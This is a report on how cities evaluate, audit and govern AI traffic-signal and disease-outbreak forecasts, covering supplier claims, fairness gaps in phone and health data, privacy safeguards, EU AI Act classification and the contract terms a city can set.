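Surtrac also has to predict which way approaching vehicles will turn. *TuSeRACT* (2018) argues that Surtrac's approximations limit it particularly when turns are uncertain. The paper proposes a method that plans for a sample of possible turns, and this method outperformed Surtrac on benchmark problems. This is consistent with the Pittsburgh results, since a system can improve on old signal plans and still be worse than a newer method.

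Google's Green Light uses driving patterns from Google Maps to recommend changes to existing signal plans, which city engineers can accept or reject. Google (2025) reports that the system covers 114 junctions in Boston and is live in 18 cities. Citing "early numbers", the company says the system could reduce stops by up to 30% and emissions at junctions by up to 10%.

"Up to" describes the best result, so the average could be much lower. The figures for stops and emissions are at least compatible. Google Research's *Green Light* attributes half of the emissions at junctions to vehicles accelerating after a stop, so 30% fewer stops might cut emissions there by about 15%. The Seattle Department of Transportation cites nearly the same figures but describes them as Google's early numbers from participating cities, so its post is not independent confirmation. Technology Magazine's *How Google's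 Project Green Light Slashes Traffic Emissions* says that Google gives each city reports on the results, such as the number of stops saved. It quotes a manager at Transport for Greater Manchester, who says the system found opportunities that his agency could not see. This suggests that Green Light is useful for deciding which signals to examine, whatever the average saving.

The best-known claims for City Brain, the traffic system that Alibaba introduced in Hangzhou in 2016, also come from the supplier. Alibaba said traffic in a trial district had sped up by 15%, and pointed to Hangzhou's fall from fifth to 57th place in a ranking of congested Chinese cities. A ranking is poor evidence, because a city can fall in it when traffic gets worse elsewhere. New metro lines or limits on car use could also reduce congestion without a change to the signals.

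#### Counting pedestrians and added traffic

Travel times, stops and emissions are measured for vehicles, so they miss the longer waits pedestrians can face when a signal gives drivers more green time. Suppose a new plan saves 1,500 drivers an hour ten seconds each but makes 600 pedestrians wait 20 seconds longer. Drivers save 250 minutes in total and pedestrians lose 200, which cancels four-fifths of the drivers' gain. Bus passengers also need to be counted separately, because a bus carrying 50 people counts as one vehicle.

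Faster roads can also attract more traffic. *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming* (2026) simulated signals whose retiming changes demand from day to day. In its main measure of success, a trip's net value is twice the time it would take on an empty road, minus the time it actually takes. A trip that needs ten minutes on an empty road and has four minutes of delay has a net value of 20 − 14 = 6 minutes.

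Suppose 1,000 people make that trip. Better signals cut the delay to three minutes, but 200 more drivers then use the road and the delay returns to four minutes. A before-and-after study of delay would show no benefit, even though the total value by this measure has risen from 6,000 to 7,200 minutes. Emissions would probably have risen too. A city therefore needs to report the number of trips as well as the delay, and decide in advance whether more driving counts as a success.

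An independent evaluation could use the method from Google's routing experiment, alternating the new and old signal plans over several months. Someone other than the supplier should choose the junctions and count pedestrians, buses and side-street traffic. Switching plans weekly would work better than switching daily, because drivers need time to adjust their routes. The evaluation would still miss slower changes, such as people starting to drive to work because the road has improved.

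### How people use forecasts

Officials can trust a forecast too much or too little. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flight task, with or without a computer aid that pointed out important events. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it missed the event 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students who watched the gauges without it. A supervisor who watches forecasts that are nearly always right is in a similar position, although the students were not traffic controllers.

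People can also abandon a good model after seeing it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015) that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less likely to choose it over a human forecaster, even when they had seen it do better than the human. This is a particular problem for surge warnings because, even with perfectly calibrated forecasts, no surge will follow four out of five warnings issued right at the 20% threshold. Officials who don't expect this may conclude that the model is broken.

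The public may react in the same way. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that US tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas that had recently had more false alarms. Other differences between areas could explain some of this, and responding to a tornado warning means taking shelter for minutes, not changing habits for weeks. But the result suggests that C should also include the harm each false alarm does to the public's response to the next warning.

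#### Human checks under time pressure

Whether a person can usefully check a forecast depends largely on how much time they have. If one supervisor oversees 20 junctions and the system proposes new timings for each every five minutes, the supervisor has 15 seconds per decision. That is too little time to compare the forecast with camera images or call someone at the scene, so the supervisor would approve most proposals without checking them. An engineer who receives a Green Light recommendation can take a week to review it, and Austin's officials had days to consider a change of stage.

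A supervisor who sees only the forecast has no basis for overruling it. People can probably oversee fast systems more effectively by setting limits in advance, such as a maximum wait for pedestrians, and reviewing the exceptions afterwards.

Disease surveillance involves a similar trade-off. The Joint Research Centre's *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) reports that in exploratory research AI helped combine scattered outbreak information faster than manual review. If a person must check every item against its source, the checking will use up much of the time saved. Checking only a random sample, plus every item that could lead to a public warning, would take less time.

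### One input among many

Fox and colleagues, who designed Austin's system, say the modelling informed the first stay-at-home order, the convention centre site and the use of hotel rooms for isolation, but they don't claim that the forecasts alone determined any decision. They say the modelling's main value was arguably to give everyone a common understanding of the risks, even when the forecasts were imperfect. Hospitals, schools and the city can plan more easily if they all prepare for the same range of outcomes.

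Interviews elsewhere give this argument some support. Resolve to Save Lives' *COVID-19 alert systems* (2026) describes a study of senior health officials in eight jurisdictions, including Singapore, South Africa and New Zealand. The study found that alert systems worked best when they had clear objectives, transparent decisions and real community involvement, and that places did better if they had set up their decision-making structures before the crisis. Some of the officials were judging systems they had run, so the study is better evidence of what officials found helpful than of how many infections the alerts prevented.

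However, people may not need a forecast to reach a common understanding. Austin's alert dashboard centred on a single graph of measured admissions with the thresholds marked on it. If that graph created the common understanding, a city could get most of the benefit without a daily forecast, though it would still need some model to set the thresholds.

When a decision has many inputs, it is hard to tell what each one contributed. Austin opened its convention centre site when admissions were high, intensive-care units were nearly full and the forecasts were pessimistic. If officials would have opened it for the first two reasons alone, the forecast added nothing to that decision, however accurate it was. The outcome can't show whether the forecast helped either, because opening a site that stays half empty may still have been the right choice at the time.

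A health department could make this question easier to answer by keeping a record. Before each weekly meeting, officials would write down what they would do without the forecast, then look at the forecast and record their final decision. Only the weeks in which the two differ can show whether the forecast helped. If there are just five such weeks in a 26-week season, the department would need several seasons, or a joint record with other cities, to have enough cases to judge. But if the decision never changes, one winter is enough to raise doubts about whether the forecast is worth paying for.

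## Whom do the data leave out, and what do they reveal?

A forecast can be accurate for a city as a whole but poor for some of its districts. Suppose a city has two districts, one with 90,000 residents and a forecast error of 5%, and the other with 10,000 residents and an error of 25%. The population-weighted error is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 25% = 7%. Someone who sees only this average can't tell that the error is five times as large in the smaller district.

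The difference matters when a city allocates resources by forecast. Suppose the two districts will need 900 and 100 courses of influenza medicine, but the forecasts are only 855 and 75. If the city divides exactly 1,000 courses in proportion to the forecasts, the larger district gets 919, which is 2% more than it needs, and the smaller one gets 81, which is 19% less than it needs, even though there was enough for both. Over several deliveries, these discrepancies would even out if the errors were random, but not if they always went the same way.

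### Streets and travellers that nobody counts

Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) report in *FairTP* that the graph network DCRNN was notably less accurate at forecasting Hong Kong's traffic in areas with few detectors. They measure unfairness as the average gap in percentage error between pairs of regions, which would be 20 points in the two-district example. A model can shrink this gap by getting worse in regions it used to forecast well, so they also track whether each detector gets its share of accurate forecasts over time. Their method trains more often on detectors with poor forecasts and samples similar numbers of detectors from each region. They report fairer forecasts on two datasets with little loss of accuracy.

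This makes better use of existing detectors but adds no information about streets without detectors. The error figures also exclude those streets, because each region's figure is an average over its detectors.

Even on well-equipped streets, loop detectors never register pedestrians and can miss bicycles. Wen, Khosla and Hoogendoorn (2025) note in *Multi-Source Transfer Learning With Spatial-Temporal Graph Neural Network* that even in the Netherlands bicycle sensors are scarce and often break down, especially in smaller municipalities. Most research on forecasting bicycle traffic therefore uses bike-sharing records, which leave out people who ride their own bicycles.

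Wen and colleagues trained a model on bicycle counts from other cities and then adjusted it to a city with few counts. Grouping the training data by similar traffic patterns worked better than training on data from a single city. Accuracy fell only slightly as they reduced the local data. A small city could try this before buying more sensors, but it would still need some local counts to check the result, because bicycle traffic varies widely between cities.

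### Checking phone data against voter records

Phone data help with these gaps only if the phones represent everyone. Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits*, tested this for SafeGraph, a company with location data from about 47 million US devices. The CDC and several cities used its data during the COVID-19 pandemic. SafeGraph had judged its sample representative by assuming that the owners of phones located in a neighbourhood overnight had the same racial mix as its residents. But in a neighbourhood where half the residents are Black, Black residents may own more or less than half of the phones in the sample.

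Elections allow an independent check because officials record who voted and where. For North Carolina's 2018 general election, the researchers matched 539,607 voters, with their age and race, to 558 polling places. They estimated each place's ordinary traffic from the days before and after the election and calculated

coverage = (phones on election day − ordinary phones) / voters

For example, if a polling place with 1,000 voters has 10 phones on an ordinary day and 30 on election day, the 20 extra phones give a coverage of 2%. The researchers excluded schools because their ordinary traffic varied too much. They also repeated the calculation for 40 other weekdays to see whether the buildings themselves could produce a false link between coverage and the voters' age or race.

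Coverage was lower at polling places with more voters over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and at those with more non-white voters (−0.11). Both correlations were more negative than on any of the other 40 days. Each correlation is weak, but the effects add up where voters are both older and non-white. The researchers divided polling places at the median for age and for race, then compared each group's share of phone traffic with its share of voters.

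| Polling places | Share of phone traffic | Share of voters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 33% | 25% | +33% |
| Younger, less white | 33% | 35% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 19% | 18% | +9% |
| Older, less white | 13% | 21% | −37% |

A health department that distributed masks based on phone traffic would therefore send 37% too few to the last group, whose members faced some of the highest risks from COVID-19.

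Smartphone ownership probably explains part of the age gap. Coston and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which 96% of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, compared with 53% of those over 65. Ownership hardly differed by race (79 to 82%), so the racial gap must have other causes, such as which apps people use, whether they share their location or how good the reception is where they live.

The audit covers one state on one day. SafeGraph had aggregated its data by place to protect privacy, so the researchers couldn't tell which voters at a polling place were missing from the data.

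Coverage may be more even elsewhere. *The scales of urban mobility shape socioeconomic mixing* (2026) found little difference in phone coverage between rich and poor neighbourhoods in nine English, French and German cities. In Brasília, *Planning for isolation?* (2026) found that richer areas were somewhat over-represented and areas with more non-white residents slightly under-represented. The paper calls these biases modest, but 27.5% of populated census tracts contained no tracked device. Neither study checked for age bias, which was the clearest effect in North Carolina, so a city would need to test its own data for it.

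### Illness that never reaches the records

Disease data leave out people who do not get tested or seek care. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 infections a week, but tests detect 40% of them in one and 20% in the other, so the city records 400 and 200 cases. A model could forecast those counts perfectly, yet a city that followed it would send the second district half as much help. Comparing forecasts with reported cases can't reveal this problem, because the same infections are missing from both.

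Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Fairness of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*, cite evidence that Latino communities had less access to COVID-19 tests and that rural areas had lower testing rates. According to CDC research they also cite, death certificates understate deaths among American Indians and Alaska Natives by 33%. Developers seldom discuss such gaps. Bavec (2025) reviewed about two dozen papers on outbreak models for a bachelor's thesis, *What are the areas of improvement for data available*, and found only three that mentioned under-sampling of minorities.

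Privacy rules remove further cases. Health agencies often withhold small counts because neighbours might recognise the patients. The CDC's public WONDER database, for example, withholds state and county figures based on fewer than ten deaths. If the districts of 90,000 and 10,000 people both have eight influenza admissions per 10,000 residents, an agency with a threshold of ten would publish the first district's 72 admissions but withhold the second's eight. A model that treats the withheld count as zero would miss the second district's outbreak, though it is as severe as the first's.

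### Measured differences in forecast error

Zhuang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Spatial Disparity in Urban Prediction Using Residual-Aware Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks*, studied forecasts of ride-hailing demand in Chicago's 77 community areas. The graph network STGCN tended to underestimate demand in areas with many non-white residents and overestimate it in areas with few. If a company positions its cars by such forecasts, passengers in the underestimated areas will wait longer and some will give up. The next model could then learn from the reduced number of recorded trips that demand there is low.

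During training, the researchers adjusted how the networks used the links between areas, based on recent errors. They also penalised errors that went in the same direction in neighbouring areas. Training needed no data on race, which privacy rules often make unavailable. On average, their measures of unfairness improved by 48% while forecast error rose by 9%.

The results behind that average vary widely. For the network AGCRN, the version with only the adjusted links reduced the index of racial disparity from 0.316 to 0.007 and raised the error by less than 1%. For STGCN, one version reduced the index from 0.337 to 0.056 but raised the error by about a third. The index measures how closely errors follow the racial make-up of an area, so it can also fall when forecasts get worse in white areas. A city should therefore check whether the error fell in the areas that previously had poor forecasts.

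Abrar and colleagues examined county-level case forecasts from 36 models in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, from July 2020 to October 2022. Counties rarely had complete case data by race, so the researchers tested whether errors were related to a county's racial composition, allowing for age, health, state and type of model. They analysed the square root of the error, so the last column of the table shows their ratios squared, which gives a rough difference in the error itself.

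| Comparison | Difference in square root of error | Approximate difference in error |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic with white | +21.6% | +48% |
| Black with white | −2.4% | −5% |
| Asian with white | −48.5% | −73% |
| Small and medium metropolitan with large metropolitan counties | +2.7% | +5% |
| Small-town and rural with large metropolitan counties | +6.5% | +13% |

The paper describes the first figure as the effect of a 1% increase in the Hispanic population. This can't be right, because an increase of ten percentage points would then make the figure seven times as large. The results make sense as a comparison between an entirely Hispanic county and an entirely white one. On that reading, a county whose Hispanic share is ten points higher would have about 4% more error. The figure for Asian residents is the least reliable because they make up only 1.5% of the average county, so a comparison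 with an entirely Asian county goes far beyond the data.

The errors are also measured per resident, not per case. A county with more COVID-19 would tend to have larger errors even if the model worked equally well there, so part of the Hispanic gap may reflect more illness. The gap also changed over time, which a single audit would have missed. In the first phase of the study, the square-root figure was 102% higher for Hispanic than for white populations, but in a later phase it was 8% lower.

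Models that used phone-mobility data had a smaller Hispanic gap than those that did not (18.5% against 31.2%, on the square-root scale). Uneven phone coverage therefore doesn't necessarily make forecasts less fair. However, different teams built these models, so other features may explain the difference.

The audit itself left out American Indians, Alaska Natives and Pacific Islanders because too few counties had enough of them for the analysis. Audits are harder to do for groups with little data.

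### Why removing names does not make location data anonymous

More detailed data could close some of these gaps, but they also reveal more about people. Suppose a file of phone locations contains code numbers instead of names. Of a million phones, 1,000 are near a certain block at seven in the morning. Twenty of those are near a particular office at ten, and only one of the twenty is at a certain gym that evening. A colleague who knows where that phone's owner was at those three times can find the owner's record and see every other place it lists, such as a clinic or a place of worship.

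In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records for 1.5 million users. The records gave only the hour and the nearest antenna, yet four points chosen at random from a person's record were enough to single out 95% of people. That share fell only slowly as the times and places became less precise.

### What the safeguards cost in accuracy

The main safeguards are to combine records into totals, add random noise, or process data on the device that collects them.

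Totals hide local differences as well as individual journeys. A city that receives only state totals would lose the 39% advantage that Kim and colleagues found for local influenza forecasts one week ahead. Totals can also conceal unfairness. *Mind the Gaps* (2025) audited a model that predicts where individual phone users will go next. Its accuracy score, calculated by small postal area, was 0.390 for white users and 0.335 for Black users. When the researchers calculated the same model's scores by county, the gap shrank from 0.055 to 0.032.

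Adding noise makes it hard to tell whether any one person is in the data. The usual standard is differential privacy, which requires that including or removing one person change the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε gives more protection. One common method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, with an average size of

Δ/ε

Here Δ is the most that one person can change the published figures. With ε = 1 and one admission per person, the published count is off by an average of one admission. That is 1.4% of the larger district's 72 admissions but 12.5% of the smaller district's eight. Location data need more noise because one person can appear many times. If someone could appear in all 24 hourly counts for a street, protecting their data for the whole day would take 24 times as much noise in each count.

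Local processing keeps the raw data on the device. For example, a roadside camera can count vehicles and send only the total. This need not make the count less accurate, but the city can no longer follow journeys between junctions or check the count against the footage. If people do not trust whoever collects the data, their phones can add noise before sending anything, for example by giving a false answer to a yes-or-no question 27% of the time, which corresponds to ε = 1.

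The table shows how each safeguard would affect the weekly admission counts in the example. The result for noise added by each person applies if every resident reports whether they were admitted.

| Safeguard | District of 90,000 (72 admissions) | District of 10,000 (8 admissions) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish only the combined total | Local figure lost | Local figure lost |
| Withhold counts below ten | Exact | Withheld |
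| Health department adds noise | Off by 1 on average | Off by 1 on average |
| Each person adds noise | Off by about 230 on average | Off by about 77 on average |

If each person added noise to their own answer, these counts would be useless, because false answers from healthy people would far outnumber the true admissions. This method works better for common events in large populations. These errors in the data could have a smaller effect on a forecast if the model averages over many weeks.

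### Better coverage without more exposure

The smaller district has the most to gain from detailed data, but its residents are also the easiest to identify, and the same amount of noise distorts its figures the most. More monitoring may also be unwelcome there. A district can be watched closely and still lack the data that would help its residents. *Estimating Black Carbon Concentration from Urban Traffic Using Vision-Based Machine Learning* (2025) cites research that found more surveillance cameras in low-income neighbourhoods, while low-cost air-quality sensors were more common in richer, mostly white ones.

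One compromise is to add up several weeks of data. Four weeks with eight admissions each make 32, which is above the threshold of ten, and noise with an average size of one is then an error of only about 3%. Waiting a month does little harm when measuring typical traffic on a quiet street, but it is far too long in a fast-growing outbreak.

A city can also improve coverage without tracking individuals, for example by putting a bicycle counter on a neglected street or sampling wastewater in an under-tested district. Where detailed records are unavoidable, a small team inside the health or traffic department could use them to calculate forecast errors by district and publish only those errors. For districts with very few cases, the team would still need to average errors over a whole season, both to protect patients and because a few weeks of small counts are weak evidence of how good the forecasts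 are.

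## Who must answer for these systems under current rules?

Several organisations usually contribute to a single forecast. In a typical traffic system, a navigation company supplies data on vehicle speeds, a software firm supplies the model, the city's traffic department decides how to use it, and elected officials approve the budget and set policy. When a forecast is wrong, each may be able to blame another.

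### One wrong forecast

Suppose a city uses phone data from a navigation company and a predictive signal controller from a software firm. On Monday the navigation company changes its filter for slow-moving phones to exclude pedestrians, without telling the city. That night the software firm installs a retrained model. On Tuesday at 17:00 the model forecasts 40 km/h on a main road where traffic is moving at 12 km/h. The controller gives the spare green time to a side road, and an ambulance loses six minutes in the queue.

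Each party has a plausible defence. The navigation company agreed to supply data but did not guarantee its accuracy. The software firm can show that its model processed the inputs correctly. The traffic department followed the firm's instructions, and the council relied on the department's advice.

An investigator could settle much of this by rerunning the forecast with each combination of filter and model.

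| | Old model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 16 km/h | 17 km/h |
| New filter | 34 km/h | 40 km/h |

Both models come within 5 km/h of the actual speed with the old filter, but are 22 and 28 km/h too high with the new one. The new filter therefore caused most of the error, and retraining made it somewhat worse. The navigation company should have announced the change, and the software firm should have checked for a sudden shift in its inputs.

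This test requires Tuesday's raw phone data, both filters and both models. If the navigation company deletes raw data after a day, or the software firm overwrites its old model, nobody can run it. The traffic department may also lack the expertise to run it. It would then have to ask the two companies to investigate themselves, and its contracts may not require them to.

Good records matter more with learned models than with conventional software. ERTICO (2023), a European partnership for intelligent transport, argued that engineers know fairly precisely what results a conventional algorithm can produce, whereas the reason for a learned model's output may be unclear. With good records, engineers can still rerun the model to find which change altered the forecast, even if nobody can explain the model's calculation.

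Outbreak forecasts often have better records, because hubs keep the teams' submissions, but the teams have weaker obligations. A city health department that consults a hub's ensemble usually has no contract with those teams, so they don't owe it a correction or an explanation. If hospitals under-report and the forecast is too low, the department has to answer for relying on it.

Elected officials can decide how many false alarms the city will accept, even though they can't be expected to check a model. If nobody asks them to decide, the supplier's default settings may determine that number instead.

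### When is a traffic system "high-risk" in the EU?

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A city that buys a signal controller is normally the deployer, while one that builds its own is both.

Most of the duties relevant here apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III of the Act lists the uses that count, and point 2 covers AI systems used as "safety components" in the management and operation of road traffic. The EU changed the definition of that term in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, under which a component can qualify in either of two ways:

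- Its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers them.

A new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance or making a service more efficient. Article 6(1b) overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

A controller sold to shorten queues probably has no safety purpose in this sense. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, the provider determines that purpose. The classification therefore depends on what happens when the controller fails. Traffic signals normally have a separate safeguard against showing green to conflicting streams. If the learned model only chooses how long each green light lasts, its failure shouldn't cause a collision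 in the middle of the junction, but it could lengthen a queue, which can hold up an ambulance.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify as high-risk a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. They note that a similar controller that also exchanges data with road users could cause crashes or obstruct ambulances. They exclude a platform that analyses traffic flow but does not directly trigger changes in traffic management. A congestion forecast on a control-room screen seems to fall under this exclusion.

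The European Commission treats some electricity forecasts in the same way. Its online guidance excludes a system that forecasts power grid imbalances, for example over 15-minute intervals, even though a malfunction could mislead operators and affect the grid's stability. The Commission's reason is that the system has no direct link to the potential harm. But it classifies a system that predicts sewage overflow affecting drinking water as a safety component, so a system isn't exempt merely because it makes predictions.

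The draft guidelines' reasoning is not entirely consistent. They exclude the flow platform partly because traffic systems can function without it, but the European Union's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure* describes safety components as "not necessary in order for the system to function". On that description, being dispensable is no reason to exclude the platform. The description also fits one of the draft's high-risk examples, a controller that runs the lights, less well than another, an optional device that detects overweight lorries on a weak bridge.

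Connecting a forecast to traffic signals can change how it is classified. Under the draft guidelines, components that together serve a listed purpose count as a single system, so a forecast that automatically feeds a signal controller would share the controller's classification. The controller would stay on the list even if an operator approved each new timing, because human involvement does not change the system's purpose.

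#### The critical-entity condition

The draft guidelines add a condition that could exempt many cities. A traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or traffic-system operator that the national government has identified as a critical entity under a separate EU directive. Zagreb's planned signals, which use machine learning to recognise vehicles and react to them, closely match the draft's high-risk example, but they would be high-risk only if Croatia has identified the responsible authority as a critical entity.

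The Commission suggests that a critical entity can require compliance with the Act in its tender without telling suppliers that it is a critical entity. This may be sensible for security, but it could leave residents unable to find out whether the Act's duties apply to the traffic lights on their street.

The condition is also open to challenge, because the word "critical" in Annex III comes directly before "digital infrastructure", and a court might decide that it does not limit "road traffic". The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) say that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) expects regulators to use them as a benchmark. The Commission published the draft in May, before the definition of a safety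 component changed, so the final version may treat signal controllers differently.

### Outbreak forecasts

Annex III does not list outbreak forecasting, and the list is exhaustive. The closest entries concern decisions about individuals, such as whether someone is eligible for healthcare services, which emergency call gets an ambulance first, or how to triage emergency patients. A forecast of next month's influenza admissions does none of these things. The Commission can add uses in areas Annex III already covers, but only if they are at least as risky as those on the list. It must also consider whether a person can override the system, which counts against listing an advisory forecast.

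| Use | Likely status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model that sets traffic lights | High-risk if the user is a critical entity | Named in the draft guidelines |
| Forecast that automatically feeds such a model | Same | Counts as part of one system |
| Congestion forecast on a screen | Not high-risk | Triggers no change directly |
| Influenza forecast for planning beds | Not high-risk | Not listed |
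| Model that ranks emergency calls or patients | High-risk | Listed in point 5(d) |

A few rules still apply to machine-learning forecasts of outbreaks. Providers and deployers of any AI system must help their staff understand AI, although the amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee a particular level of understanding. Providers and deployers may also process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to detect bias that could affect people's health or lead to discrimination. A health department could do this to check whether its forecasts are worse for some groups, but the provision doesn't require it to.

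### Duties from December 2027

The EU has postponed the main duties for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, explaining in the amending regulation that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the rules on logs, human oversight and monitoring by deployers, so cities do not have to follow them yet.

Once the rules apply, a high-risk signal controller will have to record events automatically. The provider and the city will each have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The provider will also have to declare how accurate the system is, describe foreseeable conditions that could reduce its accuracy, and design it so that a person can override or safely stop it.

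The city must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, although they may have little time to check each decision. It must also monitor the system as the instructions require. If the city has reason to believe that normal use endangers people, it must suspend the system and inform the supplier and the regulator.

These duties would only partly solve the problem of the delayed ambulance. The Act requires logs of events relevant to risks and monitoring, but does not specify that they include every forecast, its inputs and the model version. Six months of logs is also too little to compare one winter with the next. The city is responsible for the quality of input data only as far as it controls the data, which probably excludes a navigation company's filter. The provider must have a written agreement with suppliers of components and services about the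 information and help it needs from them, but the city may not be a party to it.

The city must report serious incidents immediately. These include deaths, serious harm to health and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. An evening of gridlock that harms nobody would probably not qualify, because the disruption is reversible.

Road-traffic systems are also exempt from two measures meant to inform the public or protect its rights. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use most systems on the list, but it exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic. Article 49 requires road-traffic systems to be registered at national level instead of in the EU-wide database, and it doesn't state whether the public can see the national entries.

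A provider that decides a listed system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a preparatory task, must register it in the EU database. This rule has no exception for road traffic. If the rules are read literally, the database could therefore include a traffic system that its provider considers harmless but leave out one that is high-risk.

#### Systems already on the market

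A provider can keep supplying a model without new obligations if at least one unit of that type and model was lawfully on the market before the deadline and the design does not change significantly. In the 2024 version of the Act, systems intended for public authorities had to comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Zagreb plans to connect all of its signalised junctions by 2028, so it may buy much of its equipment during this grace period. A city in that position should use the contract to require the logs and accuracy figures it wants.

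#### When the city becomes the provider

A city can take on a supplier's duties without meaning to. Suppose it buys a congestion forecast for a control-room map and later connects the forecast to the traffic lights. If the new use is high-risk, Article 25 of the EU AI Act makes the city the provider, so it has to produce the technical documentation, manage the risks and arrange the required assessment.

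The original supplier would normally have to share documentation and disclose known weaknesses, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. In that case, the city would be legally responsible for a model that it may be unable to inspect.

Retraining can have the same effect if it amounts to a substantial modification. Changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment don't count, so a city that intends to retrain a model regularly should make sure the assessment covers retraining.

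### Registers and reporting laws

Some cities have gone further than national law requires. In 2020, Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public algorithm registers that describe, among other things, the data each system uses and how people oversee it. One of Amsterdam's first entries explains how cars scan number plates to check whether drivers have paid for parking, and how inspectors are involved. Helsinki's first entries were mostly for chatbots, including one about parking.

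None of those early entries covered a traffic or outbreak forecast. An inspector can check whether one car has paid, but a congestion forecast can be right on most days and wrong whenever there is a crash. A useful entry for a forecast would therefore give its errors for different horizons and conditions, next to those of the last-value baseline.

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2022 requires city agencies to report each year on algorithmic tools that materially affect the public's rights, safety or interests. They must give each tool's name and purpose, the type and source of its data, any supplier's role and the date use began. A resident could learn from a report that the city uses a traffic model and who sold it, but the law doesn't require agencies to report error rates. Agencies also have some discretion to decide that an advisory forecast does not materially affect the public.

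Reporting which tools agencies use does not ensure that anyone checks them. A 2023 audit by the New York State Comptroller examined AI governance at four New York City agencies, responsible for policing, children's services, education and buildings. It found that the city had no effective overall framework and that the agencies had developed their own differing approaches. The audit did not cover the transport and health departments, so it is only indirect evidence about forecasting.

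Several other rules do not bind cities. Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a common format for public records of algorithmic tools, is mandatory for central government departments but voluntary for local councils. In the United States, the White House budget office's 2025 memoranda on using and buying AI bind only federal agencies. Connecticut requires only state agencies to inventory their AI systems. A Texas law does apply to local government. It requires public bodies to tell people when they are interacting with an AI system, which clearly covers a chatbot but probably not a traffic light.

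Whoever funds a system can set conditions even where no law does. Wisconsin, which paid for West Allis's adaptive signals, could require recipients of similar grants to publish independent error figures or travel-time results.

### What to put in the contract

For most cities, the purchase contract is the best chance to settle these questions in advance. The table applies four kinds of contract terms to the delayed-ambulance example. The time periods are illustrative.

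| Subject | Possible term | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Supplier keeps inputs, forecasts, outcomes and model versions for two years, and the city can export them | An investigator can rerun Tuesday's forecast |
| Testing | Someone independent tests the model on local data, including main roads at rush hour, before final payment | The city knows the normal error and can recognise an unusual one |
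| Updates | Two weeks' notice of changes to the model or data, and the old version stays available | The department learns of the new filter and can return to the old model |
| Exit | Supplier returns the city's data and error records and supports a handover of three months | The city can replace the supplier without losing its evidence |

The data supplier has to accept the same notice period as the model supplier. In the example, a clause covering only the model would not have applied to the change that caused most of the damage.

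Storing the forecasts would cost little. If each of Zagreb's 487 signalised junctions received a new set of forecasts every five minutes, a year would produce about 51 million sets. At 200 bytes each, they would fill around 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. Raw phone data take far more space and create privacy risks. The contract could require the navigation company to keep the raw data for a few weeks, and longer only after an incident.

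Testing is harder to arrange because the supplier has an interest in the result. A city could withhold several months of its own detector data, let the supplier train on the rest, and have a university compare the model with simple baselines on the withheld months. The test period should include some crashes and bad weather. Payment could depend on the model beating the best baseline by an agreed margin.

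Cities can take some of this from the GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that San José started in 2023. It publishes a standard vendor agreement and a fact sheet for suppliers to complete. The fact sheet covers training and test data, performance, update procedures and the conditions in which a system works poorly. Because the answers come from the supplier, they can guide a test of the system but can't replace it. They also need to be specific. Control-room staff who know that errors double after a crash can tell when to stop relying on the forecast, but a warning that "accuracy may fall in unusual traffic" is of little use to them.

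The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, may publish voluntary model terms for contracts between providers and their suppliers. The Commission must also issue guidance by 2 September 2027 on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, including a voluntary template. That deadline is only three months before the duties begin, and too late for contracts that cities sign this year.

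A large supplier may refuse to change its standard terms for a small city. Several cities could buy together, or a state or region could negotiate one contract for all of them. Cities, states and regions have little leverage over a free service such as a published influenza forecast, but a health department that depends on one can at least save each forecast on the day it uses it.

### How much should a city disclose?

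The best argument for disclosure is that people outside city government may notice problems that staff miss. Residents know which junction jams every afternoon, and researchers can compare results between cities. Publishing forecast errors by district could also reveal that some areas get worse predictions. Without such figures, a council deciding whether to renew a contract may have only the supplier's account of how well the system has worked.

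Disclosure takes staff time. If each register entry takes 20 hours to prepare, a city with 30 systems would need 600 hours, about a third of one employee's working year, before any updates. In a small town with one traffic engineer, that time might be better used to retime signals. A state or regional body could maintain a shared register, and software could calculate most of the error figures from the logs.

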